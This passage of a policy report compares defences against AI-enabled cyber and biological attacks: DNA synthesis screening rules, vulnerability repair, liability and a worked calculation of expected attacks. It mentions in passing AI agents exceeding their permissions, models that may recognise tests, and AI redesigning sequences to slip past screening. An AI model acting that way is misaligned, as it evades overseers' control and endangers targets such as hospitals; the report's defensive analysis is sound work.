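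Screening costs money and sometimes means turning away a paying customer, who may then go to a less careful supplier. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that sells synthetic DNA, asks Congress for enforceable rules. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists and former officials in calling for compulsory screening and record-keeping, in an open letter reproduced in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Support from major DNA suppliers is more telling than support from the AI executives, because the cost would fall mainly on the suppliers.

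### The American policy of November 2026

In April 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. In May 2025 President Trump ordered that the framework be revised or replaced. The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It takes full effect in October 2027.

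NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains the main rules:

- **Buyers.** Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
- **Suppliers.** They must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
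- **Machines.** A benchtop synthesiser, which makes DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. Limited offline use is possible under set conditions.
- **Penalties.** Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

NIST, which also houses CAISSI, has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening systems by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Here the government tests a defence instead of a model, replacing a system in which suppliers vouched for themselves. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

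The largest gap is that the policy doesn't cover people who buy DNA with private money, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports specialists' criticisms of the new US rules on synthetic DNA, originally made to the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that an attacker could buy many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy covers only new benchtop DNA synthesisers. It encourages manufacturers to buy back older ones but doesn't require them to. She also says that people can alter existing DNA without ordering a new sequence, so the supplier has nothing to screen.

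Customers may also be able to order synthetic DNA from abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and proposes adding screening to the AI talks between Washington and Beijing. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers could adopt American rules without a treaty because they want to sell to American laboratories. That incentive would be stronger if the rules covered the whole American market. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them.

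NIST also has to do all this "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that NIST will get the money. If it doesn't, suppliers may have a legal duty to use verified screening systems before NIST has verified many of them.

### How good screening has to be

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

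Suppose every supplier has a 90 per cent chance of catching a dangerous order. An attacker who could try ten suppliers without consequences would still have about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one order through (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the suppliers' mistakes are independent. Reporting makes this strategy much riskier, because the first failed attempt could lead to an investigation. Under the new American policy, approved screening systems report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

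Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers from knowing which suppliers might let an order through. This may conflict with certification, because grant holders need to know which suppliers the government has certified, and an attacker could use that information to look for uncertified ones.

AI also makes screening harder, because most systems look for similarity to known threats and a model might redesign a dangerous sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but still works. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) discusses an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses, although these infect only bacteria. Screening systems therefore need to predict what a sequence does, which is harder than comparing it with a list. An earlier American standard was due to require this from 13 October, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported less than two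 weeks beforehand that officials had still not issued the promised guidance.

Screening can't stop every biological attack, and most chemical weapons involve no DNA. The nearest equivalent for chemicals is controlling the sale of their ingredients. Border checks could catch some biological material that suppliers never see, but Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents lack standard procedures for identifying what they seize. Gronvall argues for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural outbreak.

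### Repairing software faster

In cyber security, the most useful defence outside the model is often to repair known flaws before attackers exploit them. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in October 2026 that a central monitoring service had helped the government cut its repair time from 50 days to eight. If officials found two flaws a day, that change would reduce the number open at any moment from about 100 to about 16. Successful attacks might fall by less, because some attackers exploit a flaw within hours of learning about it.

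Separately, British government staff used frontier models in a series of internal hackathons to look for unknown flaws in public sector software. They found and repaired more than 400, Infosecurity Magazine reports. This is good evidence that the models help defenders, though it would be stronger if the government had said how serious the flaws were and how many ordinary scanning tools would have found. Narayan announced that ministers would lead urgent work to extend this use of AI across government systems.

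Finding flaws faster can also create a backlog. If ten companies scan the same patient-records program, its maintainers may receive ten reports of one flaw and several reports of flaws that don't exist. Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 tries to prevent this by creating a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse has four main jobs:

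1. coordinate who scans which software, so that the scans don't duplicate or disrupt one another
2. find flaws and confirm that they are real
3. decide which repairs are most urgent
4. coordinate the distribution of the repairs

The hospital still has to install the repair, and may need to test it first, because an update that breaks a medical device could harm patients too. Publishing a repair helps attackers find the flaw, since they can compare the old software with the new version. Hospitals that update slowly may therefore be in more danger just after a repair comes out than before. The clearinghouse also needs very good security, because a list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a criminal gang.

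Software repairs don't stop a gang that logs in with a stolen password, so hospitals also need monitoring and backups. The same measures help against AI agents that exceed their permissions, because an agent that enters a network by mistake may use the same flaws as a criminal. Narayan said that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital ministry would develop ways to contain such agents if prevention fails.

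### Using tests to decide what to defend first

Test results can help organisations choose between defences. For example, the Astra models took control of AISI's best-protected range from a starting point inside the network. A hospital could reasonably conclude that it should spend some of its budget on detecting intruders already inside, rather than all of it on keeping them out. Testers could make such advice more precise by publishing which kinds of weakness the models exploited most often.

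Open models trail closed ones by a few months, so defenders have that long to prepare for a new capability before it appears in an open model. A hospital that can't replace its old computers in that time can at least isolate them from the rest of the network.

In biology, tests can show which obstacles still slow an attacker. As models get better at correcting novices' laboratory mistakes, governments have less reason to rely on attackers' lack of skill and more reason to control materials. If AISI finds that coding agents can rebuild restricted biological tools, the money spent on restricting those tools might achieve more if spent on DNA screening. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences, which would show where screening needs to improve before an attacker finds the weaknesses.

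### Liability

Liability can persuade a company to take precautions against an attack, because the company might have to pay for the harm. A developer that saw a 1 per cent chance of having to pay $500 million would have a financial reason to spend up to $5 million to remove that risk.

The incentive is weak if a court is unlikely to hold the company responsible. A hospital would have to find out which model the gang used, then show that the model made a difference and that the developer had been careless. It would also struggle to collect money from a foreign developer whose open-weight model the gang had downloaded. The damage from the worst biological attacks could exceed everything the company owns, and the company would have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay.

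A government test can strengthen a legal claim, because a developer that ignored a warning from AISI would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. This also gives cautious companies a reason to avoid voluntary testing. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by making tests compulsory, or by giving some legal protection to companies that promptly fix what testers find.

Criminal law applies to the attackers themselves. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which may deter some attackers within reach of American courts. In November, a White House AI task force made recommendations on liability for cyber attacks, according to a think-tank summary listed by Newsroom America.

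### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how access limits and outside defences combine:

expected successful attacks = attempts × chance of getting a capable model × success the model adds × chance that outside defences fail

The result counts only the extra attacks that succeed because of the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 100 attempts on hospitals in a year and can get a capable model for half of them. The model adds 2 percentage points to the chance that an attempt reaches the hospital's own defences, which fail half the time.

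| Situation | Calculation | Expected successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tighter access limits | 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Stronger hospital defences | 100 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Both, after an equally able open-weight model appears | 100 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.1 |

Without either improvement, the model causes one extra successful attack every two years on average. Either one alone reduces that to one every ten years, and both together to one every 50 years.

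The open-weight model restores the chance of access to 0.5, which cancels the benefit of the access limits. The hospitals' stronger defences still prevent four in five of the original attacks. If the hospitals had relied on access limits alone, the expected number of attacks would return to 0.5. It could rise higher, because a free download may be easier to get than the original closed model. If every attacker could get the open-weight model, the expected number would be 1 with weak defences and 0.2 with strong ones.

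The calculation leaves out testing because test results change the numbers only when someone acts on them. A developer might use the results to improve its safeguards and reduce the success the model adds from 0.02 to 0.004, which would also bring the total down to 0.1. A hospital might use the same results to decide which weakness to repair.

### What the calculation leaves out

Multiplying the numbers assumes that they are independent, which is often wrong. Skilled criminals are probably better both at getting restricted models and at evading defences. Attackers also choose their targets. If half of all hospitals would stop every attack and the other half would stop none, an attack on a randomly chosen hospital would have a 0.5 chance of success. A gang that could tell the hospitals apart would attack only the weak ones, and its chance of success would be 1.

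One change can also affect several factors. Access limits may keep a useful tool from hospital security teams as well as gangs. If the limits in the example raised the chance that defences fail from 0.5 to 0.6, the result would be 0.12 instead of 0.1, and the limits would still be worthwhile. But if they barely hindered criminals, the loss to defenders could outweigh the benefit. The number of attempts may also rise if cheap, capable models attract people who would not have tried before, or fall if better defences lead some gangs to give up.

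The calculation also counts a locked appointment system and a pandemic as one successful attack each. For biological threats, a small chance of an enormous number of deaths may matter more than the expected number of attacks, and nobody has good data on how many people attempt such attacks. This is a reason to keep several defences even when one looks sufficient on paper.

Unauthorised behaviour by agents needs a different calculation, because no criminal has to obtain the model. The expected number of incidents would be the number of tasks that companies give to agents, multiplied by the chance that an agent exceeds its permissions, the chance that the company's monitoring misses it and the chance that the outside target's defences fail. With millions of tasks, even a very low rate of misbehaviour could produce many incidents.

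### How the tools compare

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that each tool works reasonably well. "Company" means the AI developer.

| | Testing | Access limits | Release approval | Reporting duties | Outside audits | Outside defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value against cyber attacks** | High, if someone acts on the results | Medium, for a few months | Medium, for a few months | High, because attacks are frequent | Medium | High |
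| **Value against biological and chemical attacks** | Medium, because tests use stand-ins | Medium | High for models not yet published | Low, because attacks are rare | Medium | High, but screening has gaps |
| **Value against unauthorised behaviour** | Medium, because models may recognise tests | Low, because the company's own agents can cause it | Low, unless it covers internal use | High | High | Medium |
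| **Link of the chain affected** | None directly | Getting the model | Getting the model | Warning defenders | The model's help, or control of the agent | The target's defences, or the attacker's materials |
| **Speed** | Days to weeks, or months for human trials | Immediate | Weeks | Hours to weeks after discovery | Months | Hours for a repair, years for universal screening |
| **Cost** | Medium | Low for the company, higher for defenders who lose access | Medium, mostly from delay | Low | Medium | High, across many organisations |
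| **Dependence on company cooperation** | High in Britain and the US, lower in the EU | High, unless a government orders the limit | Low, if the law requires approval | High, because the company must notice and report honestly | High | Low |
| **Value once an open-weight equivalent exists** | Still warns defenders | Little | Little | Still reveals attacks, but tracing is harder | Little against misuse | Almost unchanged |
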